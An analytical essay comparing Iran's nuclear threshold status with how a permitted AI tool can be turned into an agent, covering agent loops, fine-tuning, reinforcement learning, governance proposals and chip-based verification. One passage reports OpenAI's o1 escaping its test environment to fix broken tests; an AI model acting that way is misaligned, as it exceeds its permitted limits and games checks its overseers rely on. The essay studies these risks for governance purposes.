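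A third explanation is that the programme is mostly a bargaining chip. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Iran raised enrichment after 2018 to push the United States back into the agreement, or into a new one, and went further when smaller steps had no effect. Iran had already traded away most of its enriched uranium in 2015. The 60% stock also fits this explanation because Iran built it up over four years in front of inspectors. A government racing for a bomb would normally try to shorten the time between discovery and completion.

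Bargaining cannot explain Iran's weapons research before 2003, and it explains Fordow poorly, because a secret plant gives no leverage in negotiations until others know about it. The delayed-bomb explanation fits the early years, but not the long period when Iran had the material within reach and did not build a bomb. Its supporters can say that Iran was afraid of being caught, which is plausible, but that fear could explain almost any amount of restraint.

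Hedging explains the whole period best, partly because it is consistent with so many different actions. A government that wants to keep its options open can do weapons research, stop it, give up part of its capability in a deal and later rebuild it. Iranian leaders probably also disagreed with each other, and their mix of motives changed. The view that Iran wanted a weapon is most convincing before 2003, and the view that it wanted bargaining leverage is most convincing between 2019 and 2023. After that, Iran increasingly used the programme to try to deter an attack.

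The religious ban on nuclear weapons that Iranian officials attribute to the former supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is weak evidence about Iran's nuclear intentions. Iran had a weapons project while he was in power, and a leader can reinterpret his own ruling.

### Why the capability did not protect Iran

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran faced a long conflict with two nuclear-armed opponents. Iranian officials had previously only implied that they would build a bomb if attackers crossed certain lines, but now they began to threaten it openly. The threats seemed to help at first. Brewer thinks worry about the nuclear programme contributed to a milder American response to attacks by Iran's allies in the region.

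During 2024 Israel badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, the Lebanese group Iran had relied on to retaliate. Iran's own missile attacks on Israel did limited damage. Iranian leaders then seem to have decided that boasting about the nuclear programme might provoke a strike. They tried to calm the region while quietly advancing the weapons work. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, and Brewer concludes that the programme "invited, rather than deterred, strategic attack".

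Nuclear policy specialists Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda extend the argument to the 2026 war in RealClearWorld's *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence* (2026). They hold that the United States and Israel started the war but that Iran's leaders deserve some of the blame for failing to deter it. An Iranian commander once compared deterrence to riding a bicycle, because both require constant effort. After June 2025 Iran restocked the missiles that had already failed to protect it, which gave its enemies a reason to strike again without greatly increasing the harm they would suffer if they did.

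The sequence of events supports this argument. Iran had more enriched uranium in 2025 than ever before and was less safe. But its allies and air defences had also become much weaker, so the same programme might have deterred an attack in 2022. Brewer thinks Iran met Fuhrmann's conditions for latent deterrence, although Fuhrmann had doubted it. Grajewski and Panda's argument doesn't depend on which of them is right, because threshold status that relies on an enemy's trust offers little protection when that trust is missing.

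The missing uranium also tested whether uncertainty about a country's nuclear capability could deter an attack. After June 2025, nobody outside Iran could be sure how close it was to a bomb, but that uncertainty did not prevent the attack in February 2026.

Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi argue in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* that Iran's failure vindicates North Korea, which built a weapon rather than stopping at the threshold. Other governments may well draw that lesson. But North Korea could also threaten Seoul with artillery while it built its first bombs, and few states can make a comparable threat. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack, as Iran showed when it fired missiles at Israel in 2024.

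### The debate over leaving the treaty

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in August 2026 that belonging to the NPT and the IAEA "does nothing to prevent a U.S. attack". AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes him as adding that Iran had gone further than any other country in meeting its nuclear obligations.

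Rezaei is right that membership did not protect Iran. Two nuclear-armed states, one of them a party to the treaty, bombed plants that were under safeguards, and the treaty gave Iran no remedy. But the NPT never promised its members protection from attack, and the claim about Iran's record is hard to reconcile with the findings of 2005 and 2025. A state with a clean record would have a much stronger complaint. Iran's argument may still persuade other governments, because a state that opens its plants to inspectors also gives its enemies fairly good information about what to attack.

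Iranian leaders considered leaving the treaty before the war, according to AGSI's description of a recent book by the former negotiator Hossein Mousavian. This was in 2019, after the United States had left the 2015 agreement.

Since inspectors now see only Bushehr, they would lose little information at first if Iran left the treaty. But other governments would probably take the announcement as a sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Iran would still be subject to any Security Council orders. Leaving would also strain relations with Russia, which supplies Bushehr's fuel. Melnikova (2026) writes in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* that neither Russia nor China supports withdrawal.

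In September 2026, members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to the body that sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By 23 November, they had registered several such bills but passed none. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said members would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. Rezaei has said that Iran might leave if the fighting resumes. For now, the bills therefore serve mainly as a threat, much as the uranium enriched to 60% did before the strikes.

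## How a permitted AI tool can be turned into an agent

Some proposals for governing AI divide the technology roughly as the NPT divides nuclear technology. They would allow tool AI, which answers, predicts or designs when asked and leaves any action to people. They would restrict AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and take actions themselves. This rule is much easier to enforce if turning a tool into an agent is difficult, slow or easy to notice.

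### What separates a tool from an agent

Holden Karnofsky made an influential case for the distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was reviewing a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

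In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He considered tools much safer, because a program that only displays its calculations has no reason to trick the user. He expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action.

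This separation also makes conversion easier. If one programmer can replace an instruction to act with an instruction to display, another can do the reverse. One of Karnofsky's replies to critics describes a gradual conversion. They had said that a tool might need to gather data, which is itself an action. He answered that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing some of these steps once they had seen them work as intended.

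*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, including the service of developing new services. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that agents, which these services can make, "are not central, they are products". But he also lists developing dangerous agents among the things that such services could make easier.

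Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- Affordances are the means of acting on the world.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others and pursue them.

They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control. Their definition is the most useful for judging how a tool could be turned into an agent, because it shows what a builder has to add. A good question-answering model already has the intelligence, and other software can supply much of the rest.

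### Proposals to allow tools and restrict agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of new technology. His definition of tool AI is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes some systems that act, such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow. It also includes capable question-answering systems, which are general but passive.

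Aguirre proposes four main measures:

- Developers would report the computing they use to train and run large models, starting at 10²⁵ operations in training.
- Governments would cap the total computing behind any model's output, at first at 10²⁷ operations, which was then more than any developer had used. They would also cap how fast models run.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
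- Regulators would license the more capable systems and demand stronger evidence of safety at each level.

The computing caps would limit a model's capability whether or not someone turned it into an agent. The lighter liability for passive systems is more fragile, because it depends on their staying passive. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the tool less useful, since people often want such advice, for example on how to fix a programming error.

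Bengio and his co-authors propose a two-part design called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would have no lasting goals and could output only probabilities. Its training would never reward a prediction for its effect on the world, which should remove any incentive to manipulate people.

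Bengio and colleagues would prefer AI that doesn't act, but they expect other developers to build agents anyway. So they want Scientist AI to check the actions that agents propose and block any that are too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent program that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences.

They also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answers. They propose that Scientist AI screen the questions it receives and its own answers for danger. This could protect a system that a careful developer runs, but not a copy that someone else controls.

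A later paper from Bengio's group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof covers agency that arises inside the predictor and, as the paper states, does not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. So adding one component could turn even a tool with mathematical guarantees about its own behaviour into an agent.

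### Narrow tools and general models

How easily a tool can be turned into an agent depends mostly on what it can produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and returns the protein's likely shape. Feeding that shape back into AlphaFold achieves nothing, because it cannot propose an experiment, write an email or choose a next step. Someone could connect it to a planning system and a robotic laboratory, but then the planning system would be the agent and AlphaFold one of its tools.

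A general language model, by contrast, learns from vast amounts of text that people wrote while pursuing goals, including plans, instructions and computer code. It can therefore describe the next step in almost any task. Bengio and his co-authors note that even a model trained only to predict text can work towards a goal if a program puts the goal in the input. The model then continues the text as a person with that goal might have.

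| Tool | What it returns | What a builder must add | What the result could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | A shape | A separate planner and laboratory equipment | Whatever the planner can do |
| Route planner | A route | A system that controls a vehicle | Drive |
| General language model | Text, including plans and code | A program that carries out its answers | Any task the model understands and has the means to carry out |

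Narrow scientific tools can also need far less computing than general models. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A limit on computing could therefore cover the largest general models while leaving many narrow tools unrestricted.

But a narrow tool can still be dangerous. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, because a person could act on its answers. A rule about agents addresses the danger that an AI system acts badly on its own, but does much less to stop people from misusing accurate answers.

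### A program that carries out the answers

The simplest way to convert a general model leaves the model unchanged. A builder writes an ordinary program around it that works as follows:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of commands it may request and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model returns the command it proposes to use next.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record.
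4. The program repeats these steps until the model reports that the task is finished or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks such a system to change the Saturday closing time on the shop's website from five o'clock to six. In the first round, the model proposes searching the site's files for the word "Saturday", and the program finds it in two of them. In the second, the model requests both files, which are the contact page and an old newsletter. In the third, it proposes changing the time on the contact page, and the program makes the change. Finally, the model requests the page again, checks the new time and reports that the task is finished.

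Each of the model's answers was ordinary advice that a tool might give a web designer. The system became an agent because the program carried out the advice and returned the results. If the program had shown each command to the shopkeeper and waited for approval, the system would still have been a tool by Karnofsky's definition, although the code would have been almost the same.

Researchers described this method in 2022 as ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Auto-GPT, a free program released in 2023, let a model divide a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. It attracted much attention but often got stuck or repeated itself. The programs have since improved, but the larger change is that developers now train models for this kind of work.

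A basic version takes a few dozen lines of code and no training, so most of the cost is running the model many times. How well it works depends on the model. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in the same command-line program on AgencyBench, a set of ten long projects such as building a chat system or comparing language models on a data set. A model can't meaningfully do these projects without tools. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 11.9%, Kimi K2 24.1%, Qwen3 27.5% and GLM-4.5 45.1%. All four are Chinese models from 2025, and newer models are considerably better agents.

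The loop can therefore turn a model from an adviser into an agent in an afternoon, but it can't make a weak model competent. Because the loop needs only the model's answers, a customer who can ask the model questions over the internet can build one. The company that runs the model can at least look for customers who do this, but it can't see how people use a model they have downloaded.

### Training on records of completed tasks

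A builder can improve an agent by training the model on records of successful work. Each record contains the request, the model's reasoning, the commands it used and their results. The training makes the model more likely to produce similar reasoning and commands in similar situations.

Xiao and colleagues used only 78 records, each of a successfully completed request. Sixty of the requests came from the work of professional developers and researchers, and the other 18 were based on changes to public software projects. Four doctoral students worked through the requests with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, retrying each until it succeeded. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and the longest had 152,000.

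They then trained GLM-4.5 on the 78 records and, for comparison, on three larger or more conventional sets of agent data.

| Extra training for GLM-4.5 | Records | Score on AgencyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| Records from a coding test | 260 | 29.2% |
| Web-browsing tasks | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| Coding tasks | 10,000 | 47.8% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |

The training needed very little computing. The 78 records contain about 3.3 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each model parameter. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, so one pass through the records would take at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a millionth of the amount at which Aguirre would require developers to report a model. A regulator who measured computing could detect the original training of a large model but would have little chance of noticing this step.

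These results are weaker evidence of conversion than they first appear. GLM-4.5's developers had already built it for agent work, so the experiment improved a fairly good agent. The training also closely resembled the test, since both concentrated on software and research projects and used the same command-line program. The example request that Xiao and colleagues print, a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, matches one of the ten AgencyBench tasks.

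The model improved much less on seven other measures of coding, data science and customer service. Its average score rose from about 42% to 46% with the command-line program, and from about 49% to 50% without it. A smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, doubled its AgencyBench score to 34.3%, still well below the larger model's score before training. The models seem to have learned from the 78 records how to work on a certain kind of project, using knowledge they mostly had already.

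This method also needs a person or an existing agent to produce the successful records. Xiao and colleagues could do this easily because GPT-5 was already a capable agent. If no such agent existed, people would have to demonstrate each task, which would be slower but still feasible for 78 tasks. Once one developer sells a good agent, others can use it to make more agents.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

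Reinforcement learning can train an agent without demonstrations. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. A developer can use this to produce better agents than the ones that supplied the examples, if there is a reliable way to recognise success.

Long tasks make this difficult because the model may never succeed. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it has an even chance at each step, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, so training will have almost no successes to reward. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is enough to learn from. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed in about 36% of attempts. A capable general model is therefore a much better starting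 point than an untrained one, and modest improvements at each step can make the model much more likely to finish the task.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the additional training for its R1 reasoning model cost about $294,000 in computing. This added roughly a twentieth to the cost of the base model, which was between $5 million and $6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. R1 learned mainly from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. Its training is therefore evidence of how cheaply reinforcement learning can be done, but we can't infer the cost of a good agent from it.

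Long tasks use more computing because the model has to work through a whole project before it gets a score. For example, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks as long as those in LIMI would produce about 680 million tokens, some 200 times as many as in the 78 records. The developer would also have to build the 1,000 tasks and a way to score them. Of the three methods, this one is the most like an industrial project and the one a regulator would be most likely to notice.

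Reinforcement learning also changes the model most. A loop supplies a goal from outside, and the goal disappears when the program stops. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the model's own tendency to pursue success, which Bengio and his co-authors call goal-directedness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

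The o1 case shows that such training can lead a model to take steps nobody asked for. But OpenAI had already connected o1 to a computer and given it a task, so it was already an agent when it exceeded its instructions. The case is weaker evidence that a model that can only answer questions will become an agent without anyone's help.

### Whether tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tools would be unstable, even if developers could build very good ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

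1. People use AI to get things done, and advice is only a step towards that.
2. If people must approve every action, they slow the system down and eventually add more errors than they catch.
3. A system that can choose actions also learns and reasons better.
4. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose not to act.
5. Agents will therefore be both more useful and more intelligent, and people who use them will outcompete people who don't.

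Gwern illustrates the first step with Google Maps, which Karnofsky used as his model of a tool. The argument is that drivers would rather be driven to their destination than be given excellent directions. This is convincing for chores, where people care only about the result, but less so for decisions such as choosing a medical treatment or a government policy, where people may want advice because they haven't yet decided what they want.

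The claim about delay follows from arithmetic. If human review takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only make the whole process twice as fast. Gwern also describes chess tournaments that let people play with computer help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

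Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor AI development from outside the fast part of the process, and that good human oversight adds value in design work. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions. Chess supports Gwern's argument partly because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, while people in business or politics often don't. But Drexler's answer doesn't preserve a strict line between tools and agents, because if a person sets the goal and checks the finished work, the system still takes the actions in between.

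The most original part of the argument is Gwern's claim that a system that chooses its own data can learn far more from each test than one that has to accept whatever it gets. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests, but testing at the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take only ten.

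Scientist AI is partly an answer to this. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system which only estimates probabilities can still identify the most informative experiment, which a person can then run. The engineer gains from choosing the tests well, no matter who carries them out. Much of Gwern's other evidence concerns choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image a network examines most closely. A tool can make these choices and still leave every action in the outside world to people.

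Both sides also cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Gwern points out that it became superhuman only after it stopped just predicting human moves and began playing against itself. Bengio and his co-authors reply that it could practise on imaginary games because it was given the rules, and that a model of how the world works could similarly supply Scientist AI with imaginary data. But nobody can write down the rules of an economy or a cell as they can the rules of Go. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that this approach has been less successful where a system has to learn the rules, and that researchers hadn't tried their methods at the scale of the largest models.

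An agent can always match a tool only if it refrains from acting when it should, as Gwern accepts. GLM-4.5 apparently did not, since it averaged about 49% on the seven additional measures in LIMI without the command-line program and only 42% with it. Better training should reduce this loss, but even an agent that performs as well as a tool offers less protection, because it still has the means to act.

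The commercial half of Gwern's argument has held up better than the half about intelligence. By late 2026 agents are ordinary consumer products, and people pay monthly for ones that browse the web, send email and shop for them. Companies built them because customers wanted them, as *If Anyone Builds It* also argues. Demand for agents doesn't show that tools must be less intelligent, since the same models can also just answer questions.

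Gwern says regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue. When Karnofsky and Drexler wrote, a tools-only rule would mostly have restricted future products. Now it would take away products people already use, unless it applied only to agents above some level of capability, as Aguirre's proposal does.

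## Comparing the distance from permitted capability to the forbidden one

A state that makes reactor fuel may be weeks or months from a bomb, while someone who has a general language model may be a few hours from an agent. Both could turn something lawful into something that rules forbid or, with AI, might one day forbid. But the two conversions also differ in the resources they require, who would notice them, and how easily others could repeat them.

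### Telling uses apart without giving away secrets

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a framework for comparing technologies with both military and civilian uses. They rate each technology on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how widely armed forces and businesses use it.

Telling a technology's civilian uses from its military ones depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, how its owners deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. A slow conversion gives other governments longer to notice. If the uses look alike, detecting cheating requires closer inspection.

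Inspecting a technology is riskier for the host country when the technology is widely used. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might also learn about the power systems of many other drones. An inspector at a reactor learns little about anything except the nuclear programme.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed over time and appear twice, so there are 29 cases.

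| Group | Cases | Examples | Effect on arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Few obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Close inspection needed, but often acceptable |
| Easy to tell apart, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
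| Hard to tell apart, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

A technology can move between groups, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in underground silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites moved the other way. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

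### Where nuclear technology and AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as narrow in use, with civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. Their rating covers the plants that make weapon material. States accepted close inspection of these plants because it revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

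Glaser (2025), in *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*, uses the framework to contrast older dual-use technologies with newer ones. Nuclear and space technology came from government programmes, stayed fairly separate from wider society and tended to have distinct military features. Software and autonomous machines come mostly from private companies, spread widely and often look the same in civilian and military use. Glaser's view of nuclear technology is a little more favourable than Vaynman and Volpe's, probably because a finished bomb is much easier to recognise than the purpose of an enrichment plant.

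Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any difference between a military system and a civilian one would be hidden in its code, and an inspector who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest that governments regulate what states do with it instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

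This forecast goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. The dead zone also contains only five cases, including motor vehicles and biotechnology, and biotechnology did produce a treaty, though one with serious verification problems.

A tools-only rule would also draw a different line from the one they studied, because it would separate tools from agents, and both may be civilian. This line would be harder to inspect, since a tool and an agent can run on the same model. Businesses also use general models for almost everything, so the inspector would see many of their secrets.

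### The two conversions side by side

| | From civilian nuclear capability to a bomb | From a general AI tool to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | A capable model, and chips to run it |
| Time | Weeks to years, depending on plants and stocks | Hours for a simple program, longer with extra training |
| Cost | A national programme | A short program, plus the cost of running the model |
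| Visibility | Inspectors count declared material but can miss secret plants | A company can watch its customers, but not people who have downloaded its model |
| Ease of copying | Designs are easy to copy, but each bomb needs its own material | Model and program both copy at almost no cost |
| Capable actors | About 15 countries | Anyone with a good model and suitable hardware |
| Reversibility | A state can dilute or export its material, but its engineers keep their knowledge | The operator can stop an agent at once, but nobody can recall a released model |

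The figure of 15 countries is Harris's 2016 count of those with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and it has hardly changed since. By contrast, the number of people who can build a good agent grows whenever a developer releases a better model. In October 2026 *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. A company that keeps its model secret therefore delays this spread by months.

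Agents seem only partly better than bombs on reversibility. An operator can stop an agent in a moment, but because stopping it destroys nothing, the operator can restart it just as quickly. A state that dilutes its highly enriched uranium has to repeat the enrichment to get it back.

### A stock of uranium and a copy of a model

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state holds 5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, all of it under safeguards. Its enrichment plant is a tenth of the size needed to supply one large reactor. By a standard calculation, the state could make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from about 825 kg of its stock by running the plant for about six weeks. The whole stock would yield six significant quantities in about eight months.

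If inspectors visited once a month, they would discover the diversion at least ten days before the first of these was ready. By the IAEA's planning figures, the state would then need one to three weeks to make the metal parts, even if it had already finished the rest of the weapon. It would also have lost time rearranging its centrifuges. Other governments would have a few weeks to threaten, bargain or attack, and would face at most a handful of bombs.

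Suppose a company has downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model available to anyone, and owns one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents such hardware can run by replaying real programming sessions and adding agents until the system becomes too slow (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for this hardware, so the rack could run about 4,100 agents at once. Its chips would draw a little under 70 kilowatts, about as much as one fast charger for electric cars.

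The company could write the necessary program in an afternoon, and a monthly inspection might come four weeks too late. With eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, which ran only 1.4 agents each, it could run 11 agents. Nvidia tuned the setup for its new chips, while Artificial Analysis prepared the H200 setup, so some of the gap between the chips may come from software.

Sharing also works differently. If the state gave half its uranium to an ally, each would have enough for three bombs. If the company sent its model to a partner, both would have the whole model, and the partner would need only chips.

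### Why slow conversion mattered

These differences support an argument against any rule that allows general models and forbids only agents:

1. Governments can live with a rival's permitted capability if they would have time to respond to its misuse.
2. Nuclear latency usually gave them time, because conversion was slow and inspectors could see much of it.
3. Scarce material also meant that a successful cheat would have only a few bombs at first.
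4. A general model's owner can convert it within hours, out of sight, and others can copy the result.
5. Such a rule would therefore tolerate latency without the protections that made it tolerable in the nuclear case.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models that spread easily once released.

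The nuclear record mostly supports the first two steps. Iran's programme became much harder for its enemies to tolerate as its breakout time fell to about a week. Yet Japan could turn some of its plutonium into weapon parts within weeks, and most governments accept this because they trust Japan or its alliance with the United States. Trust can partly make up for a short breakout time, but it would be much less useful for a rule on AI, which would have to cover thousands of companies and perhaps millions of individuals.

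In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed secret nuclear plants. But in each case, outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. Slow conversion gave inspectors and intelligence agencies time to recover from their mistakes. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger system that includes the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, though the states that accept the protocol are probably those least inclined to cheat.

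### Whether chips could take the place of uranium

The third and fourth steps of the argument leave out hardware. A model costs almost nothing to copy, but each running copy needs part of a chip, so running a million agents takes a great many chips. AI on a large scale no longer fits Harris's 2016 description of cyber weapons as needing no special materials or facilities.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can detect advanced chips, count them and deny them to particular users, and that only a few companies can make them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so two governments could cover most of it.

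Baker thinks inspectors could check compliance with rules on AI using mechanisms built into the chips. This would partly answer Vaynman and Volpe, because inspectors could examine hardware without reading a company's code. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all have already done so for their nuclear plants. By Baker's rough estimate, the inspections would cost no more than nuclear safeguards do. Two preparations would have to come first. One is a secure way to check chips without exposing private data. The other is a small inspection system that governments could later expand, just as every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

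However, Baker is writing about training, which takes thousands of specialised chips working together, while agents can run on a few chips in many separate places. Baker's cost estimate also assumes that ordinary commercial chips offer no loophole, which is much less safe to assume for running a model than for training one.

Small errors in counting chips would matter too. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If inspectors missed 0.1% of those chips, the missing chips could still run 1.9 million agents. For today's most capable models, which need more computing, the paper's figures imply about 33,000 to 170,000 agents. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large reprocessing plants.

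Some chips escape the existing controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. The data also show that investigators can find smuggling on this scale, though apparently after the chips have arrived.

A limit on computing power would also weaken as hardware improves. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares this growth in the capacity to run agents with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power. At those rates, a fixed limit on raw computing power would allow about three-quarters more agents after one year. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb changes far more slowly than the computing power needed to run an agent.

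Counting chips also does not show how they are used, because the same chips can answer questions or run agents. Artificial Analysis notes that programming agents work through as many as 200 rounds, repeatedly return to the same long text, and mostly produce short commands. A company that hosts a model could look for this pattern to detect agents, but a person asking many questions about a long document would look similar. An outside inspector would also need access to customers' records, which again raises the problem of secrets.

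Chips are therefore a reasonable counterpart to weapon material when the danger comes from very large numbers of AI agents, but restricting them offers little protection against someone who needs only a few agents.

### Narrow tools and single agents

Narrow tools such as protein-structure predictors have hardly any latency, so the argument about fast conversion does not apply to them. They are more like a power reactor running on imported fuel than an enrichment plant. A government could allow such tools freely and restrict only general models.

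A rule that favoured narrow tools would help less than it seems to, because people increasingly use general models for specialised work. According to Epoch AI, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge help from language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Many scientists would still want general models, which someone can easily convert to forbidden uses.

A more basic objection is that an agent is not comparable to a bomb. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, so the NPT has to prevent every conversion. Most agents do office work, and a rule on them could still succeed despite thousands of violations if each did little harm. A conversion that produces something mostly harmless is therefore less worrying than one that produces a bomb, even if it happens faster.

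The objection is right about ordinary agents, but some can already do serious damage. Bogaart and her co-authors describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This is far from destroying a city, but a small criminal group could afford to repeat it.

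The objection is weaker if agents become dangerous mainly in large numbers, because a few illegal ones would matter little and governments can count the chips needed to run more. It is stronger if a single very capable agent could cause a catastrophe, since one violation might be too many and the agent could run on hardware that no inspector would find. In that case, the model itself would be the better counterpart to weapon material, and governments would have to control who holds it because they could not rely on seeing what people do with it.

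### What the analogy is good for

Critics often say that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of them do not depend on close similarity. Hatz identifies three uses for the analogy:

- It supplies concepts. For example, some writers have adapted nuclear deterrence into a theory in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their systems.
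- It gives warnings. Soviet spies penetrated the wartime American bomb project, which suggests that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to protect its lead.
- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international ownership of all dangerous nuclear plants.

Hatz adds that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful lesson. This is true, but it makes the analogy rather hard to fault, because both successes and failures count in its favour. The review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it cannot show whether nuclear technology is a better guide than fields such as biotechnology or computer security, where materials are easier to obtain and private companies matter more.

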